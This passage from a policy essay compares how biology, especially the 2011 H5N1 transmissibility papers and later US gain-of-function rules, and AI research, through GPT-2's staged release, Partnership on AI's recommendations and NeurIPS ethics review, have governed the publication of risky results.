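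In February 2003 a group of journal editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, announced that they might sometimes have to change or refuse a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefits, a decision they kept for themselves. Later that year a National Academies committee chaired by the MIT geneticist Gerald Fink agreed that scientists and journals should go on deciding what to publish. The committee's study, usually called the Fink report, listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed beforehand, including making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it infect new species and making a vaccine useless. The committee wanted the local biosafety committees that NIH already required for gene splicing to do the reviewing.

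It also recommended a national advisory board, and in 2004 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), with up to 25 voting members and a staff at NIH. The board had no power over researchers or journals. In 2005 officials consulted it about a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, and it recommended publication. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he would have printed the paper even if the board had advised against it, unless the government had classified the paper.

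### Two papers and a request

The bird flu strain H5N1 rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. By the end of 2011 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted fewer than 600 human cases since 2003, and nearly six in ten of those patients had died. The true death rate is probably lower, because doctors miss mild cases. Virologists disagreed about whether H5N1 could ever spread among people as ordinary flu does.

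Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately studied whether bird flu could become able to spread through the air between mammals, both with NIH money. Each team altered the virus and produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. By the time the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) saw the papers, Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta.

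The board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but omit methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this advice to the journals as a request on 20 December 2011. NIH had paid for both studies, but President Reagan's directive on fundamental research gave it little room to impose secrecy after awarding the grants. Both journals agreed to wait. *Science* made its cooperation conditional on a government plan for sending the omitted details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

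Supporters of the request argued that even a small chance of someone releasing such a virus was too high, because a flu pandemic can kill millions. Opponents replied that countries with infected poultry needed to know which genetic changes to watch for. Fouchier added that his methods were standard, so leaving them out would not stop a competent virologist.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. The pause, meant to give governments time to discuss the research, lasted about a year. As with the biologists' pause before Asilomar, nobody could punish a signatory who broke it. But the flu researchers acted later, after Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished the experiments that caused the alarm.

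### The board changes its mind

In February 2012 WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers. Most were flu specialists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The group wanted both papers published in full, after more time to explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety. It saw little use in shortened versions, because nobody could quickly set up a system for deciding who should get the missing details. Countries such as Indonesia supplied virus samples to foreign laboratories and expected to share in the benefits, so a list of approved readers would also have been a diplomatic problem.

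American law also complicated partial publication. Details withheld from publication might fall outside the export rules' exemption for published research, and sharing them might then require a licence for each foreign recipient. If a federal agency held the full papers, someone might obtain them through a freedom of information request.

At a meeting in Washington at the end of February, Fouchier also corrected the public impression of his virus, explaining that ferrets infected through the air had not died. NIH asked the NSABB to look at revised versions of both papers. The members met behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March, heard from the authors and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable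 anyone to endanger the public and could help with monitoring the virus.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota who had voted against Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that officials had chosen the speakers and the agenda to get this result. The meeting was closed, so outsiders cannot determine whether he was right. The board had new information, including the clearer account of the ferrets, but it had also learned that its first recommendation was almost impossible to carry out.

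*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Publication was delayed by several months, but both authors kept full credit.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which, unlike the earlier permissions, was compulsory. The government had decided that sending his manuscript to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology under European Union rules on dual-use goods. Breaking those rules is a criminal offence. Fouchier at first said he would send the paper without a licence, but then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

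Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. The European rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that neither exemption applied, because Fouchier's work had a practical aim and his paper contained something new. The European Society for Virology protested to the European Commission that the ruling could require virologists to get a licence for ordinary papers.

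In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the judgment aside on procedural grounds. The court thought Erasmus no longer had a stake in the case because the government had granted the licence. The Dutch courts therefore never gave a final ruling on whether a scientist needs a licence to submit a paper.

The Netherlands made publication depend on official approval, backed by criminal penalties, which the NSABB could not do. The Dutch government approved the paper within weeks, so the case shows that a government can demand a licence, but little about what would happen if it refused one.

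### From the 2012 policy to the 2025 order

The American rules that followed each had a different trigger, but the enforcer hardly changed.

| Rule | Trigger | Enforcer | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, March 2012 | The dispute over the two papers | Federal agencies that fund research | Seven types of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Accidents in government laboratories | The White House, through the funding agencies | Experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
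| Review framework, December 2017 | The end of the pause | The Department of Health and Human Services | Its own grants for making potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous |
| Combined policy, May 2024 | COVID-19 and a new NSABB review | Federal agencies that fund research | A much longer list of agents, plus pathogens with pandemic potential |
| Executive order, May 2025 | President Trump's belief that COVID-19 came from a laboratory | The White House, through the funding agencies | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research and some work abroad |

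The White House released the 2012 policy on 29 March, the day the NSABB met to reconsider the papers. The policy covered only experiments that involved one of 15 listed agents, such as anthrax, Ebola virus or H5N1, and might produce one of seven listed effects, such as resistance to treatment. The NSABB had proposed a similar system in 2007, and the effects resembled the Fink report's seven experiments. The dispute created the political urgency to adopt a plan that had been available for years, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. In September 2014 a companion policy required universities and other institutions to identify such projects themselves and manage the risks.

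Laboratory accidents prompted the 2014 pause. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, but they made it harder to trust that laboratories could contain a more dangerous flu virus. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, helped lead a group of scientists who called for curbs on gain-of-function experiments. The government stopped new funding for this research and encouraged researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

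NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a panel to review proposals before the department funded them. Over the next five years, funding agencies sent the panel only a handful of projects. Reporters at *Science* discovered in 2019 that the panel had approved work in both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories without announcing it.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than 14 months.

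### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include greater transmissibility, a wider range of hosts, resistance to treatment, the return of an extinct pathogen and the creation of a mirror organism. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

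The senior researcher on each grant application must declare in writing whether the work might fall under the ban. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work outside the prohibited category. A single government review body then advises the agency, normally within 90 days. The same body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers reported no such risk. If a funded project unexpectedly falls under the ban, the researcher must stop the work and report it within 24 hours.

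An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Grant contracts will also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to sue people who obtain federal money dishonestly. A false declaration could therefore cost a university more than the grant.

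These penalties are severe on paper, but the system was not yet working in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects that NIH had already flagged on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. One passage of the policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance, while another gives them until January 2027. In late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the policy under future changes. It also listed a draft NIH biosafety policy that would replace the gene-splicing Guidelines and cover a wider range of hazardous biological research.

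### Why journals stayed free

If agencies could not reduce a project's risk enough, the 2012 policy let them ask the authors to remove details voluntarily, classify the work, or refuse or end the funding. If an author was willing to lose the grant, only classification could legally prevent publication.

The 2026 policy is stricter about experiments but almost as lenient with journals. Publishers "should consider" setting up a review procedure, and editors "could consider" giving a risky manuscript closer scrutiny than ordinary peer review. An editor who ignores both suggestions faces no penalty. Authors have to describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal requests it.

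The government has one indirect way to influence a paper. The definition of serious consequences includes an "information hazard", meaning harm from knowledge itself, and a researcher's risk plan may limit how the team shares its results or commit it to warning a publisher before submitting. A researcher who breaks a plan written into the grant could lose the money, and the *Snepp* ruling might help the government defend such a condition in court. But the government could not stop the journal from printing the paper.

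Controlling experiments also made sense because the fear had changed. In 2011 the main worry was that someone would copy the method. After the accidents of 2014, and even more after COVID-19, officials worried at least as much about a virus escaping from a lab. Censoring a paper does not prevent an escape, but stopping the experiment that would create the virus prevents both its escape and its publication.

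This approach works only if a reviewer can see the danger in the proposal. The bird flu teams were testing whether H5N1 could become transmissible, so a reviewer could have spotted the risk before they began. The mousepox team was not trying to make a deadlier virus. The 2026 rule on unexpected results would now require a federally funded team in the same position to stop and report, but the team would already know the result, and the rule would not prevent it from publishing.

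### The trouble with lists, and with doing without them

The 2012 policy covered 15 agents. Mousepox was not among them, so the policy would not have applied to the experiment that had worried people a decade earlier. The virus behind the 2003 SARS epidemic was not on the list either. In January 2018 a Canadian team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct, from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Tonix, an American drug company, had paid for the work, hoping to develop a better smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. The American policy did not cover the work, which used a virus not on the list, took place in Canada and was privately funded. *PLOS ONE* published the paper after its own committee on dual-use research had reviewed it.

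*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb 2026), written for a federation of biology societies, explains that earlier American frameworks depended on a limited list of regulated pathogens. The 2026 policy replaced the list with a judgement about consequences. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the change in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, because he thinks no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do. He notes that most of the seven prohibited outcomes had appeared in the Fink report more than twenty years earlier. He thinks the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and it clearly seems to.

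The drawback is that researchers may not know whether a project is allowed. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules since at least 2014, said the new policy could be either too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the American debate. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, went further and called it an attempt to chill all infectious-disease research. As a reason for concern, the same report notes that about half of the 40 projects NIH paused in 2025 as possible gain-of-function research involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

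The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that a ban would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). ASM's members depend on the grants in question, so they have a stake in the outcome. Gronvall's and Lipsitch's criticisms are harder to dismiss because both work on preventing biological disasters.

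A researcher can check a project against a list in minutes. The broader test can catch a hazard nobody has listed, but it requires someone to predict what an experiment might lead to. Biologists have argued over such predictions since the Fink report, even though they can study the effects of physical organisms in animals. An AI researcher predicting the misuse of a general training method would have less evidence to work from.

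### Beyond the reach of a grant

NIH grants gave the US government some power over Fouchier in Rotterdam, as they had over Martin Cline's work abroad, but only while he wanted American money. In September 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the Chinese laboratory at the centre of the COVID-19 leak allegations, from federal funding for ten years. The institute lost a source of money, but the ban did not close it or stop its scientists from publishing. In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth Alliance, the New York organisation that had passed American money to the institute, for five years. EcoHealth suffered more because it depended heavily on federal grants.

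The 2026 policy extends this power a little. A university that receives any federal life-science money must look for risky projects paid for by others and report them to its main federal funder every year. Its researchers can still go ahead with a privately funded project unless the university stops them. Laboratories with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, though ignoring the advice may count against them if they later apply for a grant or contract. Officials write in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such research by American organisations would take a new statute. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, reported in November that a working group would explore further regulation and legislation, including for private funding.

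Private funding would leave a much larger gap in an agency's oversight of AI research than it leaves in NIH's oversight of biology. Academic virologists rely heavily on government grants, and few companies would pay to make a flu virus spread more easily, whereas the largest AI developers pay for their own research.

Officials have also left biology done entirely on a computer out of the rules. Under the 2026 policy, a researcher may build software that designs new pathogens, or use it to design one, unless a foreign organisation of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes making the organism. The White House science office is due to set up a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI, but the policy does not let the group review papers before publication.

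## GPT-2: one company's staged release and the recommendations that followed

The bird flu researchers delayed their papers because a government board asked them to, but OpenAI had no such request when it withheld most of a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019. It released the model in stages over nine months and asked other AI researchers to discuss when they should publish. During that time, other groups built their own versions, and one group put its version online. In 2021 the discussion led to recommendations that nobody had the power to enforce.

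### What OpenAI kept back

GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text, and can continue any passage a user gives it by doing so repeatedly. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages linked from Reddit, using links that users had voted up. The full model has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 wrote reasonable passages about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

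OpenAI's staff worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. The company published a technical paper, a small version of the model with 124 million parameters and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It expected some researchers to reproduce the model, but hoped to limit who could do so at first and to gain time for discussion. It also thought that nobody could control research on the underlying techniques without slowing down AI as a whole. It therefore restricted the model but described the method publicly.

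In February OpenAI had no timetable for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review describes the "staged release" that OpenAI announced in May as a change of position.

| 2019 | Largest version available | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
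| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models, and a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

Meanwhile researchers at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the larger versions. They signed non-commercial agreements, used a secure connection to the model, or both. The agreements were legally binding, but only on the people who signed them.

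### Publicity, evidence and reproducibility

Some critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and newspapers had taken up the idea of AI research that was "too dangerous to release". A former OpenAI intern discussed the accusation in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), but also described being shocked by how well the model wrote. OpenAI got a great deal of attention, whatever its motive. It was probably not just protecting a product, since it released the full model nine months later.

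The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected that the company had hinted at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, mainly because few people had yet argued that side carefully. The Gradient, an online magazine, published both an appeal to OpenAI to release the model and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake text had never been easier to make and that social media had never been a more important source of news.

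Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, changed his reasons for favouring release. He first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that this made openness more important. He may have been right the second time, but because he favoured release in both cases, his position did not depend much on how dangerous he thought the models were.

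The complaint about reproducibility was easier to test, because students at two universities tried to rebuild the model.

### How quickly others caught up

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, rebuilt the full GPT-2 model by June 2019. He planned to publish it but decided not to after talking to other researchers.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, went ahead in August, six months after OpenAI's announcement. Neither had worked on language models before. As Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2*, they found a substitute for each part OpenAI had withheld:

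- For the data, they collected popular links from Reddit, downloaded the pages, kept the English ones and removed near-duplicates.
- For the training code, they adapted the code of Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to write fake news.
- For the weights, they trained the model themselves on about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google supplied.

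The Grover team had at first withheld the weights of its own largest model but published its code, which the Brown students needed.

The students' model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most tests, but the students could not tell whether they had filtered their data in the same way. They tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers for details, without success. Because OpenAI withheld its data and code, the students could not check its results exactly, though they could still build a similar model.

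By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face withheld its largest model, and AI21 Labs released only a version of its model about the size of the GPT-2 models already available. Other groups had released larger models by November.

Matching GPT-2's performance has since become very cheap. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put the original training cost at about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with about three hours of computing, for about $73. The cost had fallen roughly 2.5-fold every year.

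### What misuse OpenAI found

OpenAI watched websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but few seemed to have the skill to do it. The discussion had died down by mid-May. The OpenAI team thought press coverage of its own announcement had prompted the discussion, which is the attention hazard Ovadya and Whittlestone warned about the same year.

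By November OpenAI had still found "no strong evidence of misuse", but it admitted that it could not see everything, since skilled criminals and government agencies do not plan on public forums. It also knew that several governments had experimented with the model. Researchers at Middlebury trained the model further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts until it wrote propaganda for each ideology, which showed that extremists could use it.

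In one Cornell experiment, 72% of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Readers gave text from the three larger versions, in order of size, credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two as one reason for releasing the full model.

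It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented anything. The model may never have been very dangerous, since in 2019 users still had to supervise it closely to get consistently convincing messages. Or the delay may have discouraged people who would otherwise have tried to misuse it. The Brown version had been available since August and OpenAI had seen no wave of abuse by November, but that was only a few months.

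Detection did not offer much protection. OpenAI's program caught about 95% of the full model's writing, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. On a website that receives a million genuine posts a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of them would flag 50,000, compared with 1,000 for one that wrongly flagged 0.1%.

### Two kinds of collective action problem

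Before the announcement, OpenAI's staff were unsure whether and how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and afterwards they were largely unable to find out how replication attempts were going. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, analysed a similar difficulty in companies' decisions about how much to spend on safety.

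Their definition of a collective action problem requires only that each participant expects to do better by not cooperating. An older, stricter definition requires that each participant does better by not cooperating whatever the others do. The kind of rule that would help depends on which definition applies.

Suppose laboratories A and B have each built a model that criminals could misuse, and each can either hold its model back or publish it. The points below stand for everything a laboratory cares about, including profit, credit and the harm to others.

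| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A publishes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 points by publishing and 3 by holding back. If B publishes, A gets 1 by publishing and 0 by holding back. A does better by publishing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore publish and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each would gain a point by breaking it.

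If a funder or government took 2 points from any laboratory that published, publishing alone would be worth 2 and publishing when the other did too would be worth −1, so holding back would be the better choice in both cases. Askell and colleagues think drug companies do not race each other to sell unsafe medicines because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for safety failures.

Now suppose that a laboratory gets less from publishing alone, perhaps because the public would blame it for the harm. The value of publishing alone falls from 4 to 2, and the other values stay the same.

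| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A publishes** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is an assurance game. A still does better by publishing if B publishes, but by holding back if B holds back. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 3*p* points from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from publishing. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is more than one half. To hold back, A needs only evidence that B will probably do the same, which regular contact between laboratories or an inspector's report might supply. Joliot took roughly this view in 1939, when he accepted the principle of secrecy but wanted every capable laboratory to join.

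Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier, and each matches something in the tables. One is trust, which raises *p*. The others are a larger shared gain from cooperating, a smaller loss for a laboratory that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a worse result when everyone defects.

The GPT-2 release looked partly like an assurance game, since several laboratories copied OpenAI's caution although nobody would have punished them for ignoring it. But they gave up little by waiting a few months to release a research model. With a model that brings in billions of dollars, a laboratory would gain much more by releasing alone, and the situation would be closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

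### The unilateralist's curse

Neither table accounts for the Brown students' decision. They published because they thought it would help people defend themselves against fake text, not to beat OpenAI to a profit. A researcher with that belief will publish even knowing that every rival is holding back.

When many groups can each publish the same result, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 groups have a dangerous result, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%.

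With only five groups, the chance would fall to 23%. More careful groups would also help, but even if each had only a 1% chance of publishing, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one of 20 groups would publish. To keep the total below 10%, each group could make the wrong decision only about once in 200 times.

Groups could instead agree to follow the majority, so that one mistaken group could not publish alone. Something similar happened informally when Leahy gave up his plan after talking to other researchers, though the Brown students had the same information and decided differently.

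The curse works in reverse if every group has a veto. If a result is useful and harmless, and each of the 20 groups has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them blocks the paper. A voting rule avoids both errors better than letting any one group publish or block a paper alone, but someone has to run the vote and make the losers accept it.

### What a delay buys

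The open-weight lag is the time between when a closed model appears and when an open-weight model of about the same ability, one that anyone can download, appears. For GPT-2 it was about six months. OpenAI continued to withhold its own weights until November, although the public could already download a model of that size.

A developer who withholds a model's weights gains time only until someone else releases an equivalent model. Solaiman, who led the work on OpenAI's GPT-2 report, wrote in 2023 that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A few months may be enough to test a detector, but not to change how banks identify customers by phone.

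The delay matters most for people who cannot train a model themselves. Someone with $5,000 could not have afforded to train GPT-2 in 2019 and, at Karpathy's rate of decline in training costs, would have had to wait a little over two years. Once anyone posted the weights, that person could download them instead. An intelligence agency with $50,000 could have trained its own copy whether or not the weights were public. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills.

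Researchers often defend publication by arguing that another group would soon publish the same thing. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe advise researchers to disregard this argument and ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. Their advice is sensible for a field trying to agree on a rule, but a laboratory that follows it alone may end up with the zero payoff in the prisoner's dilemma table.

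### When publication helps defenders

Critics of OpenAI often appealed to the norms of computer security, where researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the software company first and publish the details later. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay for only about a month, and OpenAI had taken much longer. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison was misleading and proposed judging a publication by how much it adds to what attackers and defenders could do without it.

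An attacker gains little from a paper if he could have discovered the same thing himself or if he cannot understand or use it. The paper most helps people between these extremes, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a new idea helps skilled attackers who had not thought of it, while releasing trained weights helps people who could not pay for training.

Defenders gain from a paper if they learn something new from it, a remedy exists, and they can distribute that remedy cheaply. Software companies can often send out a fix in an update. But in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

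Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI resemble the locks more than the software. They cite criminals who copied a chief executive's voice to trick a company into sending money. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that they cannot change quickly. Detection may not be enough either. When the Grover team removed the fake articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Defenders such as Facebook also employ many AI researchers, so they may learn less from a published paper than smaller attackers do.

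They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from examples and did not measure how often this happens. They considered only how publication affects deliberate misuse, leaving out other benefits such as economic growth and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing. Their conclusion gives researchers a reason to check a risky paper before publishing it, but does not show that they should withhold it.

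The large majority of AI papers pose no special danger, which is the first argument for publishing by default. Partnership on AI, the non-profit that took up OpenAI's call for a discussion, argues that open work lets others find errors, repeat experiments and study harms, and that it brings useful technology to the public instead of leaving it to one company. Within months, people had used GPT-2 to correct grammar, complete code, write poetry and run a text adventure game. A rule that slowed every release to prevent abuse would have delayed these uses, and OpenAI never found the abuses it feared.

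The Grover team and the Brown students also argued that the best detector of fake text is a model that can write it. OpenAI's experiments partly support this, since detectors trained on the output of larger models were more accurate. But in May OpenAI had released about 250,000 sample texts from each size of GPT-2 under each setting it tried, while still withholding the two largest models. Researchers could therefore train detectors without the weights.

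Openness seems the right default for AI research in general, because so many papers are harmless and their benefits are so widespread. The case for openness is weaker for the trained weights of models that can impersonate people, because defenders can often work with samples or supervised access, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

### The Partnership on AI project

OpenAI and the non-profit Partnership on AI held a discussion of publication norms in March 2019 and began a joint project in June. In 2020 Partnership on AI consulted small groups of researchers, ran a workshop with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and another at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and studied how biologists and security researchers handle risky results. Its staff found little agreement. Some researchers thought the uses of their work were not their concern, while others felt responsible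 but did not know what to do.

On 6 May 2021 Partnership on AI published six recommendations, two for each of three groups.

1. Individual researchers should report more in their papers, including what is new, why they did the work, its likely consequences and how much computing it took.
2. They should make it normal to discuss those consequences with colleagues.
3. Research leaders should review possible consequences early, when a team is still choosing what to study.
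4. They should praise researchers who point out risks.
5. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have considered consequences, as they already judge how well authors know earlier work.
6. They should set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, for papers that may be too risky to publish in full.

The computing figure shows others how much it would cost to copy the result, including what criminals would probably have to spend. The separate review would look for ways to publish part of a risky paper, for example by removing details, releasing a model in stages or giving code only to vetted people.

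Partnership on AI could not enforce these recommendations, because it awards no degrees or licences and does not decide which papers conferences accept. It encouraged authors to add the extra information "voluntarily". Its white paper carried a notice that it did not represent the views of any particular member organisation, so members had not promised to follow it. Conferences could have enforced the last two recommendations by rejecting papers, but each would have had to choose to do so.

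The white paper mentioned grantmakers but left recommendations for them to later versions, although funders had been the main enforcers in biology. A funder's rule would have missed much of the research done at companies, but at least some academics would have risked losing funding if they broke it.

The staff also saw that penalties could backfire, because authors would stop describing serious risks if doing so got their papers rejected. The staff therefore warned conferences not to rely on authors' own accounts when judging danger. Someone else would have to assess it, but AI had no agreed scale of risk. The white paper offered an admittedly incomplete list of warning signs, which would cover much ordinary work on language models. The signs included methods that make some activity "vastly more scalable" or help a machine impersonate a person.

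The project suggested that researchers protect their credit for delayed papers by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper's file. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the code, but once the paper is released, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the file is the same. A researcher could therefore withhold a result and still prove priority later. The project also suggested a log of delayed papers that researchers could show to employers. Like the physicists' 1939 plan to record submission dates, the scheme depends on colleagues and employers giving credit for work they have not yet read.

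OpenAI had chosen its own partners for the staged release of GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral outside body, a "staged release board," choose who could test a model early, so that testers would not fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

It is hard to find a practice that began because of the six recommendations. Staged release came earlier, and in 2020 NeurIPS had already required authors to discuss the wider impact of their work. The white paper expressed the hope that it would be revised and extended to other groups. In September 2026 the project's web page still presented the 2021 document as its result and mentioned no later version.

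## NeurIPS: what the largest AI conference could and could not require

Partnership on AI could only suggest that conferences review risky papers separately. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, had already tried this in 2020. Its organisers can reject papers, which matters to researchers because accepted papers help them get jobs and promotions. They also receive submissions from universities and companies in many countries, so no other body in AI comes as close to enforcing a rule on the whole field. In the first two years of ethics review, they rejected about half a dozen papers on ethical grounds, out of more than 18,000 submissions. In March 2026 they announced a rule about who could submit and rewrote it within days.

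### The 2020 impact statements

For the 2020 conference, the organisers required every author to include a statement on the wider impact of the work, covering harms as well as benefits. The forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* noted that they also warned they might reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) reports that authors also had to make financial disclosures for the first time.

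The organisers recruited an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers, according to their account, reprinted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper, for example because it might cause harm or increase unfair bias. The ethics reviewers then read the 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The organisers rejected four of these and accepted seven on conditions. Some authors had to discuss risks more clearly in their statements, and others had to change the work itself, for instance by removing a problematic dataset.

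NeurIPS received 9,454 submissions in 2020 and accepted 1,900, according to the blog post *My Criteria for Reviewing Papers* (2020). The conference rejected four submissions on ethical grounds, about one in 2,400, and more than 7,500 for other reasons.

The blogger at Computational Complexity could not tell what criteria the organisers had used for the four rejections. The blogger thought rejecting a paper might be legitimate if its authors had broken professional ethics or used biased data, but saw a fine line between that and rejecting it for its conclusions or research question. The objection to unclear criteria is a good one, because authors who don't know why four papers were rejected cannot tell whether their own will be. It is also unclear whether any of the four was rejected because its results were dangerous to publish. Jack Poulson of the watchdog group Tech Inquiry was more positive.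 He saw "a lot of value" in getting researchers to think about consequences at all, according to a news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

### Ethics review as education

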